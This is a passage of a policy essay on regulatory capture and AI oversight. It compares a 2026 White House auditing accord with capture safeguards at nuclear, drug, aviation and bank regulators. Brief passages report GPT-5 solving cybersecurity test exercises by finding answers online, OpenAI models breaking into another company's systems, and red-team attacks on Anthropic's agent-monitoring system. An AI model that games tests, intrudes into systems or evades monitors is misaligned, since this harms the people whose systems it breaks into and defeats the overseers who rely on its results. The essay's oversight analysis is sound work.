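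On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

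*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the six companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of separately. This could weaken relational capture, because officials would have fewer private dealings with any one company. It could also let the companies settle on a common position before officials hear from any of them, which would make it harder for officials to notice where the companies disagree. Japan's nuclear utilities negotiated with their regulators through a trade association in much this way before the Fukushima accident.

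### Whom the auditors answer to

The September accord says each company should "partner with" an external auditor, and the December statement says it will "hire" one. The company therefore chooses its auditor. Hiring normally means paying too, and neither text names another source of money. Plants in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, who reported far less pollution than independent checks found.

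The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board. The accord calls the committee independent, so its members should have some distance from the managers who run the models, but they are still directors of the company. The passage that creates the committee does not mention sending the reports to the government or the public, so an official might know that an audit had taken place and still have to ask the company what the auditor found.

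The accord asks the auditor to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which means as their designer intended. If a company means to check one in every thousand conversations for signs of misuse, and does so, an auditor could honestly approve that control even if one in a thousand is far too few. The December statement describes a broader job, which is to "monitor model safety". A company that wanted a narrow audit could cite the accord against an auditor who relied on the December statement to demand more.

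Each company must hire its auditor by December 31, a month before it needs minimum standards for its controls, so it may choose the auditor before anyone knows what the auditor will check. The companies have also agreed to develop standards together, which gives them a large part in deciding what counts as passing their own audits. Faisal notes that the "critical areas" the controls must cover are not yet defined and that the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

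There is also no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The task force's 120 days could run out before any auditor reports, leaving the government to decide how to handle AI without the evidence the accord was supposed to produce.

A good audit is still possible under the accord. It allows an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so a company could pick a group like METR, which took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic. A company that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims has a reason to choose someone hard to please, but the accord also allows companies to choose someone much more lenient.

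### Why a body that can lose access stays on good terms

Officials can have a reason to go easy on a developer even if they don't like it. Suppose that each test an institute runs does 10 points of good even if only the developer hears about the flaws, because the developer fixes some of them. Publishing the flaws adds 15 points, because customers and other researchers can respond. The institute expects to run nine more tests of this developer's models, so if publication offends the developer and it ends the agreement, the institute loses at least 90 points of future benefit.

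With these invented numbers, publishing is worth the risk only if the chance of losing access is below 15 in 90, or about 17%. An official who thinks the chance is 25% will keep quiet, even if she cares only about the public and nobody at the company has threatened her. If the law guaranteed access, the chance would be close to zero and she would publish.

Keeping quiet also does harm that she may overlook. Once readers realise that the institute holds back its harshest findings, they can learn little from a mild report, even an accurate one. The institute would then give the false comfort that Olney expected from the railway commission.

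A company may be quite unlikely to shut out government testers after a bad report. Doing so would attract attention, particularly if its rivals continued to give access, and the company might also need the same government's contracts or permission for something else. But officials have to guess the risk from how the company's staff react to criticism, which gives them a reason to watch the staff's moods. An examiner at the New York Fed had a similar worry after meeting Goldman Sachs, even though the Fed had legal powers over the bank.

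This caution can turn into rapport. An official who spends months avoiding offence may come to see the company's side more readily, as the advisers in the valuation experiments did. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether she was protecting her access or had changed her mind.

### Looking for softened findings

Little direct evidence shows whether AI oversight bodies have softened findings to keep access. A softened report is hard to tell from a favourable one without an earlier draft to compare. Congressional staff obtained such drafts for aducanumab, but no inquiry has yet done so for an AI oversight body.

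At least one published finding counts against the suspicion of capture. Although OpenAI had a testing agreement with NIST, the institute reported that GPT-5 had solved some of CAISI's cybersecurity exercises by finding the answers online. The finding was embarrassing but gave little reason to delay or withdraw the model. A CAISI finding that was seriously damaging to one of the five companies would be stronger evidence.

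The GLM-5.2 report suggests another way to check whether fear of losing access softens CAISI's reports. CAISI has no agreement with Z.ai to protect, so if the fear has this effect, CAISI should write more harshly about Z.ai's models than about American ones with similar flaws. But even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. The agreements are meant partly to help the government understand international competition in AI, and officials may judge a Chinese model more severely because they see China as a rival.

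Officials and companies have also begun to reassure the public together. On December 3, the task force and the six companies jointly repeated the government's view that the recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That view may well be correct, and speaking together may have prevented some confusion. But an official who later came to think the danger was greater would have to contradict both the companies and her own government.

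## Designs that have kept regulators sceptical in other sectors

Regulators of nuclear plants, banks, medicines and airlines also depend on the firms they oversee, and they have tried many ways to keep their officials sceptical. Agencies have often kept a rule for years without measuring its effect, so the fact that some of these designs are decades old is only weak evidence that they work.

### Moving officials on

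Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has posted resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where they can check for themselves what the owners report. Congress worried that such close contact would make inspectors lose their objectivity, so the NRC at first limited each posting to three years. Rotation should weaken relational capture, because inspectors leave before their ties to the staff grow too strong. It also gives each new inspector the chance to notice what the last one missed.

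*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) describes repeated changes to the NRC's limit on how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant. The NRC raised the limit to five years in 1981, when high mortgage rates made moving expensive and many inspectors were leaving. In 1983 Congress's audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), objected to compulsory moves, partly because an inspector typically needed one to two years to get to know a plant. The NRC dropped the fixed limit in 1984, went back to five years in 1988, and later moved to seven, at first as a pilot that would also save money on relocations. In September 2025 it approved ten years, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025).

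If an inspector needs 18 months to learn a plant, she works at full proficiency for half of a three-year posting, 70% of a five-year one, 79% of a seven-year one and 85% of a ten-year one. Extending the limit on postings from three years to five therefore adds much more expertise than extending it from seven to ten.

The latest extension was mainly about staffing. In *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) supported it because the posts were hard to fill, and did not mention objectivity. The NRC plans to assess how the change affects recruitment and retention, but that will not show whether inspectors become more lenient. Callan, who ran the agency's operations, wrote that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but gave no measurements.

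Many inspectors left long before they reached the limit. In the 1997 fiscal year, 39 inspectors, or 22%, left the programme, twice the rate of three years earlier. That November, inspectors below the senior grade had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years, so many were probably still learning about it.

The seven-year limit on each tour also has a gap. In 2024 the NRC began allowing inspectors to serve more than one tour at the same plant, even without a break. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) called the guidance inconsistent after investigating a complaint about an inspector who returned to work at a neighbouring plant with the same owner. It found that the posting broke no rule.

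The NRC also has cheaper safeguards. It discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with the staff (NRC, 2022). Under an NRC manual (2026), they also spend at least a week a year inspecting another site "to enhance objectivity". These visits let inspectors compare their own plant with another. They may also strengthen the professional identity that seemed to protect the Dutch supervisors whom Veltrop and de Haan surveyed.

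Bank regulators differ in which staff they rotate. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rotate, every five years, the people who lead supervision of large banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotates its lead examiners but not its case managers, who review examiners' reports and coordinate all communication with a large bank. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* adds that a small bank may not have the same lead examiner for more than two examinations in a row.

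Examiners at two banks told GAO that case managers had shown bias, including by meeting informally with the banks in ways that may have been inappropriate. GAO recommended that the FDIC consider rotating case managers, but the FDIC disagreed. A few examiners' accounts cannot show how common the problem is. The Federal Reserve already required rotation and was still slow to take forceful action against Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023.

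Rotation can also even out differences between examiners that have nothing to do with friendship. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, found that a US bank's rating depends partly on who examines it, even when its finances are the same. Without rotation, a bank with an unusually lenient examiner could benefit for years.

Losing experienced examiners has drawbacks, though. In *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover*, Alix (2026) reports that 35% of surveyed bank leaders thought their latest examiner was inexperienced compared with earlier years. Job cuts and resignations caused much of this turnover, and bankers may prefer examiners they already know, so the survey is weak evidence about planned rotation.

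### What happens when a successor is due

The best statistical evidence for rotation comes from a study of loan officers at a multinational bank's branch in Argentina, *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008). Each officer managed the bank's relationship with several companies and rated their risk from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended handing a company to a different officer after three years.

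During the first two years, the ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same companies and worse at predicting defaults. By the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, after the researchers adjusted for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, the same officers were still in charge but a successor was likely to take over, and the ratings had become informative again. Companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than companies rated 1.

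The improvement also appeared where the officer ended up keeping the company, so the prospect of a successor was enough to cause it. Computer-generated ratings based on financial data showed no such pattern, so the companies themselves probably had not changed.

Career worries explain this better than friendship does. Officers who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15% fewer companies, but the damage was two to four times as large if a successor exposed the bad news instead. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably secure, did not change their reporting.

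A regulator may also be reluctant to find fault with a plant or safety system she once approved, even if she dislikes the owner. Rotation helps by replacing her with someone who has no past approval to defend. If people are candid because a handover is approaching, a ten-year limit between rotations leaves them without that pressure for years.

Rotation has a poorer record among company auditors. Some countries require companies to change audit firms after a fixed time, while others, including the United States, only require the firm to assign a new partner. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies, of which 43 favoured rotation, 41 opposed it, 33 were neutral and 11 were mixed.

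Counting studies gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, and many of these did not observe compulsory rotation. Of the 80 that looked only at changing the firm, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Researchers there often compared long-serving auditors with new ones, but a company that keeps the same auditor for 20 years may differ in other ways from one that changes auditors often. Governments have been undecided too. Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975. Spain, Greece and the Czech Republic introduced the requirement and then dropped it, before the European Union imposed it from 2016.

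*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, is one of the strongest studies of changing audit partners, and it found little benefit. It used confidential data on US audits from 2008 to 2014, covering 2,385 mandatory partner changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not decline the longer a partner stayed, and there was little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh look. Audits took more hours after a change, although fees fell.

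A new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client and may hesitate to criticise a colleague's earlier work, so the result may not apply to a public inspector. Florida's restaurant inspectors are a closer comparison, and new inspectors found violations that returning ones had missed or let pass. Publishing how long auditors have served may be a cheaper option. *Audit regulation and auditors’ behaviour* (2025) reports some evidence that audit quality rose when US regulators required this. The improvement was not clearly larger among long-serving auditors, which suggests that extra scrutiny made all auditors more careful.

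### Rerunning the company's data

Rotation changes who reads a company's evidence, but the new official may still see only what the company selected. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this by asking for the records of individual patients, so its statisticians can repeat the company's analysis and try others.

Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and 100 take a placebo. Of the 80 who finish the drug, 60 improve, or 75%. Of the 95 who finish the placebo, 57 improve, or 60%. The company reports an advantage of 15 percentage points. A reviewer who counts dropouts as failures gets 60% and 57%, an advantage of only 3 points. The company's figure is accurate, but the reviewer could not have calculated hers from a summary that left out the dropouts.

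In 2000 a medical journal published the first six months of results from a large safety study of the painkiller celecoxib. They suggested that the drug caused fewer serious ulcer complications than older painkillers. FDA reviewers also had the study's later results, in which the advantage largely disappeared, and the FDA kept the ulcer warning on the drug's label. Because the reviewers had the full data, they could reach a different conclusion from the journal's readers without thinking the drug's maker dishonest.

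Reanalysis can also raise a false alarm. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, reviewed patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and argued that the company's count had missed heart problems. The FDA restricted the drug, partly because of wider doubts about its safety. Researchers at Duke University then reassessed the trial at the manufacturer's expense and got results similar to the original ones. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of the restrictions.

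It is hard to tell how often reanalysis changes a decision. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally relied much more than the FDA on companies' own analyses, and only began a pilot with patient-level data in 2022. Yet Kashoki and colleagues (2020) found that the two agencies had reached the same decision on more than 90% of 107 applications. One possible reason is that most companies apply to both agencies. If they expect the FDA to reanalyse their data, they have a reason to be careful with the figures they send to Europe as well.

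Reanalysis of a company's data is meant to prevent information capture, in which a regulator comes to depend on the company's account of the evidence. It requires skilled statisticians and time. Companies' fees have paid for a growing share of FDA drug reviews since 1992, which gives the agency a financial reason to keep the industry content. Reanalysis also cannot recover data the company never collected, or stop a manager from disregarding the result, as FDA statisticians found when the agency approved aducanumab despite their objections.

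### Investigators with nothing to defend

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may have approved its design, its airline and its pilots' training. An FAA investigator who found fault with any of these might be criticising a colleague's decision. Congress therefore gave accident investigation to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and in 1975 made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation. The NTSB publishes what it thinks caused an accident, including any mistakes by the FAA, and recommends changes.

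This separation mainly prevents officials from judging their own past decisions. Investigators still depend on the industry's knowledge, because the NTSB asks manufacturers and airlines to supply experts, who help gather the facts but do not take part in the final analysis. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the NTSB commissioned from the policy research organisation RAND, warned that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest. The engineers who best understand a failed part may work for its manufacturer, which may face lawsuits over it.

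The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which lets it give independent warnings, but the FAA can reject them. In 1988, after a fire in an airliner's cargo hold, the NTSB recommended fire detectors and extinguishers in holds of that type, but the FAA decided that they would cost too much. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 and killed all 110 people on board. The FAA required the equipment two years later.

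Nobody has measured how many crashes the NTSB has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1975, but better engines, navigation and training also contributed. The case for a separate investigator rests on individual investigations and on the reasonable idea that people find it hard to investigate themselves.

### Reports that go to NASA

Accident investigators start work only after an accident. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made much the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning on to other airlines.

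The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which does aviation research but does not regulate pilots, took over collecting the reports. It removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, though the waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

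This is a good example of trust that helps a regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent in well over a million reports, many of which the FAA would probably never have received otherwise. Airlines also have less control over information, because a pilot can describe a hazard without asking an employer. The reports have led to corrections in charts and procedures. The programme has therefore probably improved safety, although nobody can compare the same period with and without it.

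People who report safety problems to NASA trust it because it can't punish them and keeps their names secret, so the system doesn't depend on friendships between officials and airline managers. But the FAA gives up some penalties, and nobody can follow up a report once NASA has removed the identifying details. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since a rise may only mean that more people are reporting it.

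Trust had worse results when an airline reported directly to its regulator. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a disclosure programme, that it had missed inspections for cracks on dozens of planes. An FAA supervisor let the planes keep flying for days. The airline's liaison with the FAA had previously worked there under the same supervisor. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and the transport department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's relationship with the airline had become too collaborative. The airline had disclosed the problem as the programme intended, but the supervisor failed to act on it properly.

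### Giving the public side its own experts

Under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, a public interest group has the same information as the regulator, joins the regulator's negotiations with the firm and can itself take the firm to court. To get a lenient deal, a firm would have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite expected that some groups might also become too close to industry, so they wanted to let rival groups compete for the role.

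The power to enforce matters because regulators can hear objections and go ahead anyway. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed rules that would free national banks from more state laws. According to Kwak, the OCC received more than 2,700 comment letters, and most of the ones that weren't form letters opposed the rules. The OCC changed some details but kept the core of the proposal.

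Full tripartism is rare, so the argument for it is mostly theoretical. A group with the power to sue could also obstruct a sensible compromise, or use confidential information in a campaign. Some countries have adopted parts of it. In the Australian state of Victoria, for example, workers' safety representatives can issue a provisional notice ordering an employer to fix a hazard, and the employer can ask a government inspector to review the notice.

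Consumer advocates for electricity and gas customers are a more common version of this design. When a US utility asks a state commission to let it raise prices, it brings lawyers, accountants and engineers. A household that would pay a few dollars more each month has little reason to hire its own. Most states therefore fund an office to represent customers, often through a charge on the utilities. Its staff can question the company's witnesses and present their own calculations. This reduces information capture because the commission hears from two sides that understand the accounts.

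Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) studied decisions on electricity prices and found that commissions in states with a consumer advocate's office tended to allow utilities lower profits. States that create this office may already be more sympathetic to customers, so it may not explain the whole difference. Lower profits do not always serve the public either, because a utility that earns too little may put off repairs. Still, this is better evidence than most designs have, because it comes from commissions' decisions, not just from whether the office existed.

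Advisory committees provide outside expertise without taking a side. The FDA asks panels of doctors, statisticians and patient representatives to vote in public on difficult applications. An official who has grown enthusiastic about a drug then has to explain that enthusiasm to people who did not work with the company. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that between 2010 and 2021 the FDA approved 97% of drugs after a favourable vote and 33% after an unfavourable one.

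Good evidence would persuade both the advisers and the FDA, so these figures do not show that the votes changed the FDA's decisions. The 33% shows that a committee cannot stop a determined agency. The FDA also decides when to call a meeting and what to ask, and it held far fewer meetings in 2021 than a decade earlier. Advisers can also have ties to companies. Pham-Kanter (2014) found that advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, while those with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

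### Protecting disagreement inside the agency

Some agencies try to make use of the sceptics they already employ. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees with a document can decline to approve it and attach their reasons. An employee who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. A panel that includes a member chosen from names the employee suggests then examines the opinion. A senior manager decides the outcome, and the employee can appeal.

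Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can file a formal dissent, called a differing professional opinion, for a panel to review. An objection can therefore get past a manager who has become too close to a company. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one about nearby earthquake faults. He argued that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed that essential equipment could withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost an appeal in 2014. The panel may well have been right, but the procedure made the agency answer the objection in writing. Peck had worked alongside the plant's staff for about five years and still recommended about the most expensive step its owner could face.

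It is less clear whether dissenters suffer for using these procedures. In an internal NRC study in 2018, some employees who had raised concerns said they had faced reprisals. Their accounts cannot show whether a worse appraisal was punishment, since a manager might have had other reasons for it. But even an exaggerated fear of reprisal can keep people silent. To learn more, the agency would have to compare dissenters' later pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues.

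The procedures also take up experts' time, sometimes on minor disputes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a policy group, wants quicker decisions, ways to end a case early, and more effort on the disagreements that matter most for safety. These changes could save work, but they would give managers more say over which objections get a full hearing.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve make room for disagreement in ordinary decisions by having examiners, managers and specialists hold a "vetting" meeting before they settle important findings about a large bank. The FDIC does not require one. Examiners of two of the four FDIC-supervised banks that GAO asked about said FDIC managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting them. One lead examiner learned of the deletions only when the bank was about to get the final report.

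GAO wants the FDIC to hold such meetings and record any dissent. The record is important because trying to reach consensus in a meeting can soften a finding, as Beim found at the New York Fed. Regulators have not always welcomed the idea. In 2019 GAO made nine recommendations to the OCC on capture risk, including that it document examiners' internal deliberations before major decisions. The OCC agreed with only one and disagreed with five.

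### Restricting private contact and later jobs

A company that meets staff of the Federal Communications Commission about a pending rule must normally file a summary within two business days. Most lobbying on a decision must stop shortly before the vote. Rules like these let opponents see what the company argued and reply to it. They weaken information capture, and may weaken relational capture if officials behave more formally when they know others will read about the meeting.

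Rules on private contact with industry can fail, as they did at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC managers may hold private "drop-in" meetings with industry for general conversation, but should not discuss technical details that could influence a decision. At one such meeting in August 2019, managers and industry representatives discussed the agency's experiments on a type of explosive electrical fault, a possible safety problem. The representatives asked the NRC to stop the tests, and a manager did so the same day.

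The representatives had said they were worried about the test procedures, and the manager agreed. But the NRC later ran the cancelled tests in essentially the same way, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. The stoppage left the NRC with about $437,000 of unusable work, and repeating the tests cost about $377,000. The public had no notice or record of the discussion. The NRC has since written a new procedure for drop-in meetings.

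The inspector general learned of this only because someone complained, so contact rules need an office that can investigate breaches. In *Accelerating NRC Reform* (July 2025), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade group, recommended "streamlining" the NRC's inspector general, along with the agency's research and investigations offices. That might save money, but it could make breaches harder to find.

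Stricter rules can make officials reluctant to have useful conversations. Companies may also hold back early news of a problem if they have to publish it before they understand the problem. Meeting logs are still useful to researchers, who could not have counted industry's contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency without written records.

Cooling-off periods restrict the jobs regulators can take after they leave. A senior US bank examiner must generally wait a year before working for a bank she supervised. After the Southwest case, the FAA barred airlines from using former inspectors as their representatives to the agency if the inspectors had overseen them in the past two years. The bank rule mostly targets materialist capture, since it makes a quick reward harder to offer. The FAA's rule also targets relational capture, because it keeps a former inspector from lobbying recent colleagues.

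Many US officials face a one-year limit on contacting their old agency after they leave if their salary passes a certain level. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022) found an unusual number of federal salaries just below that level, particularly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. Some officials had apparently given up a pay rise to avoid the limit. The limit therefore matters to them, but this does not show that it makes anyone a tougher regulator. It might even make lawyers less tough if they pursue cases hard to impress future employers.

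Agencies also have to know where their former staff go. In 2017 GAO found that the Federal Reserve had revolving-door policies but did not systematically collect the employment data needed to apply them, according to RegReport (2017). GAO later found that the FDIC had no process for deciding when to review the work of examiners who had accepted jobs at regulated firms, according to a summary by Mondaq. Such a review could reveal lenient findings that a cooling-off period would not correct.

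### Ranking the designs by evidence

The table ranks the designs by the strength of the evidence behind them, which is not necessarily the order of how well they work.

| Design | Best kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks of a firm's data | Randomised, but as part of a package | More honest audits in Gujarat |
| Rotation | Randomised in the laboratory, statistical in the field | Less bribery and better loan ratings, but little gain from new US audit partners |
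| Consumer advocates | Statistical | Lower allowed profits for utilities |
| Advisory committees | Statistical | The FDA usually follows the votes, for reasons that may have little to do with them |
| Cooling-off periods | Statistical | Some officials avoid the rule, and any effect on decisions is unclear |
| Separate accident investigators | Cases only | Independent warnings, which the regulator can reject |
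| Confidential reports to NASA | Cases only | Hazards that might otherwise have stayed hidden |
| Procedures for dissent | Cases only | Written answers to objections |
| Meeting logs and contact limits | Cases only | A visible record, and some breaches |
| Full tripartism | Mostly theory | Few real examples |

The Gujarat trial tested private auditors, and no trial has randomly assigned any of these designs to a public regulator and measured how strict its officials became.

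Often the only evidence that the NRC's time limits, procedures for dissent, contact rules and cooling-off periods worked is that an agency adopted the rule and kept it. The NRC could have tested whether inspectors who stay longer miss more by introducing the ten-year limit first at a randomly chosen half of its plants, and sending visiting teams to repeat some of the inspections at all of them.

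## Which designs suit AI oversight

A nuclear regulator that reassigns an inspector can usually find another engineer who understands reactors and doesn't know the plant's staff, but an AI oversight body may not be able to find a comparable replacement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of the most advanced models, mostly at a handful of non-profits and government institutes.

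Many of the experts who could evaluate AI systems have ties to the companies that build them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites researchers who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff, who also tend to think alike about AI's risks. Many experts own shares in the companies. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before launching AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Universities could supply more evaluators, but Birhane and colleagues point out that AI companies also sponsor PhDs and pay some academics' salaries.

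Models also change quickly. A resident inspector may spend 18 months learning a nuclear plant, but few people would still be using an AI model by the time a tester had studied it for that long. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Secrecy limits what evaluators can publish. Companies want to protect their methods, and evaluators keep test questions private because a developer could train a model on them. In biology, even the answers to a test may be dangerous. Most bodies that test models also cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

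### Testing capacity of the government's own

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government, along with public computing infrastructure for AI. This should reduce information capture because, as von Knebel notes, understaffed regulators depend more on the firms they oversee.

Public computers would let officials run any model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They could test it for as long as they liked without asking permission. But the most capable models usually stay on their developers' computers, and a government would still need the company's cooperation or a law to test those.

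A government would benefit from having its own experts in both cases, as the NSA's cryptographers showed. However, it will probably have to hire its first experts from the labs. Public agencies also face salary caps and changes of political direction, which is why Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a body overseeing evaluators might sit outside government.

### Paying auditors through a pool

The White House accord lets each company hire its own auditor, and recent legislation mostly does the same. From 2028, Illinois will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill pending in committee (LegiScan, 2026), would also have the largest developers choose their own verifiers from those the government has licensed. It would go further than the accord by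 letting verifiers see unredacted material and having them send each report to the government and the company at the same time.

Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers pay into a common fund instead. A separate administrator would choose and pay the verifier for each evaluation, and neither companies nor verifiers would help govern the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

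Developers' payments would have to be compulsory. Meta set up a trust with an initial $130 million for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust gives the board some distance from Meta, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the fund.

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for a pool, though it tested several changes at once. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation in which an evaluator paid through fees and money from funders published scores slightly further from models' true quality. The effect was about 0.01, in only two runs, so it adds little evidence. Brundage and colleagues consider the evidence too thin to recommend any one payment model, although they want companies to stop paying their auditors directly.

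They also suggest that insurers could pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, and an insurer has little reason to pay to measure a risk it doesn't cover.

A pool would work less well with so few verifiers. If five organisations qualified and each developer had two evaluations a year, a developer would meet the same verifier every two and a half years on average, and the verifier's staff might still have friends at the company or hope for a job there. But the verifier would no longer need to please the company to get work, which conflict-of-interest rules may not achieve. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. To keep every client below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size, and only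 six companies signed the White House accord.

### Licensed regulators that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the goals of regulation and license several private regulators to pursue them. Each AI company would have to choose a regulator, and the regulators would compete on cost and quality. The government could suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that missed the goals. Competition might produce better ways of testing models than a single agency would find. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee.

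One objection is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, so capture would move from the government to the private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a design to prevent this. Developers join voluntarily, and in return people harmed by someone else's misuse of a model can't sue its developer. If the government revokes a negligent regulator's licence, every developer that uses that regulator loses this protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

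Suppose five developers share the most lenient regulator, and each has a 5% chance a year of an accident that would justify revoking the regulator's licence. If the government always revokes it, each developer has a 23% chance a year of losing its protection from lawsuits, compared with 5% if it had the regulator to itself. This gives developers a good reason to avoid a lax regulator that everyone else uses. But revoking the licence would expose five large companies to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate. If they revoked it after only one in five such accidents, the risk would fall back to about 5%.

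The government would also have trouble judging the regulators. It can count the loans banks make, but it can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which regulator was too lenient. Until it had a record of smaller incidents, it would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

The private regulators would also need staff from the same small group. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market mathematically, raises the possibility that AI companies' employees would leave to found these regulators. Ball accepts this is a problem and suggests making staff sell their shares and limiting the proportion who come from the industry.

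### Evaluators inside the company

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, based on how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. The first roughly matches the best current practice. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so even a good audit still relies partly on trust.

One way to rely less on personal trust is to work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems. The investigators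 had worse access than in the Anthropic pilot and could not query the model involved.

Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, because models and safeguards keep changing. This would create something like the NRC's resident inspectors, but with far fewer people available to replace them. Kalkar and colleagues see the growing use of embedded evaluators as an early sign of capture, since the company still sets most of the terms. Neither group has data on whether embedded evaluators become more lenient. An oversight body could get much of the benefit and limit the risk by having embedded staff gather the evidence and other people grade it.

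Safeguards from financial auditing, such as auditor rotation and whistleblower protection, could also help. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) recommends both but warns that audits can become a ritual that produces documents but little assurance.

### Professional identity

Wei and colleagues match most kinds of industry influence with possible remedies. For group identity, they list none and call for more research.

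Professional identity could plausibly help protect AI evaluators from capture, since it seemed to protect the Dutch financial supervisors somewhat. But AI evaluators often do much the same job as safety researchers at the labs, whereas bank supervisors and bankers belong to different professions. Encouraging evaluators to think of themselves as AI safety researchers could therefore bring them closer to the labs. They would need to see themselves as inspectors, with their own qualifications and a code of conduct that can end their careers if they break it.

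Even that might not be enough, because accountancy has long had all of this, and the experienced auditors Moore and colleagues tested still leaned towards the company that had supposedly hired them.

Kalkar and colleagues propose certifying evaluators and, where possible, hiding test cases in their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. An oversight body could also use such cases to measure favouritism, by giving two evaluators the same results under different developers' names and comparing their grades. A consistent gap over many pairs would show that the name affected the grades. The body could then test whether training or a stronger professional identity narrowed the gap.

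### A demonstration officials could trust

Until someone runs that experiment, an oversight body can arrange its work so that less depends on how officials feel about a developer. For example, a company may want to show that its safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Six steps would make its demonstration close to an independent evaluation, though nobody has tested the whole sequence on AI.

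| Step | Failure it prevents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the questions and the deciding result | Officials lower the standard afterwards | Mostly reasoning, and common practice in science |
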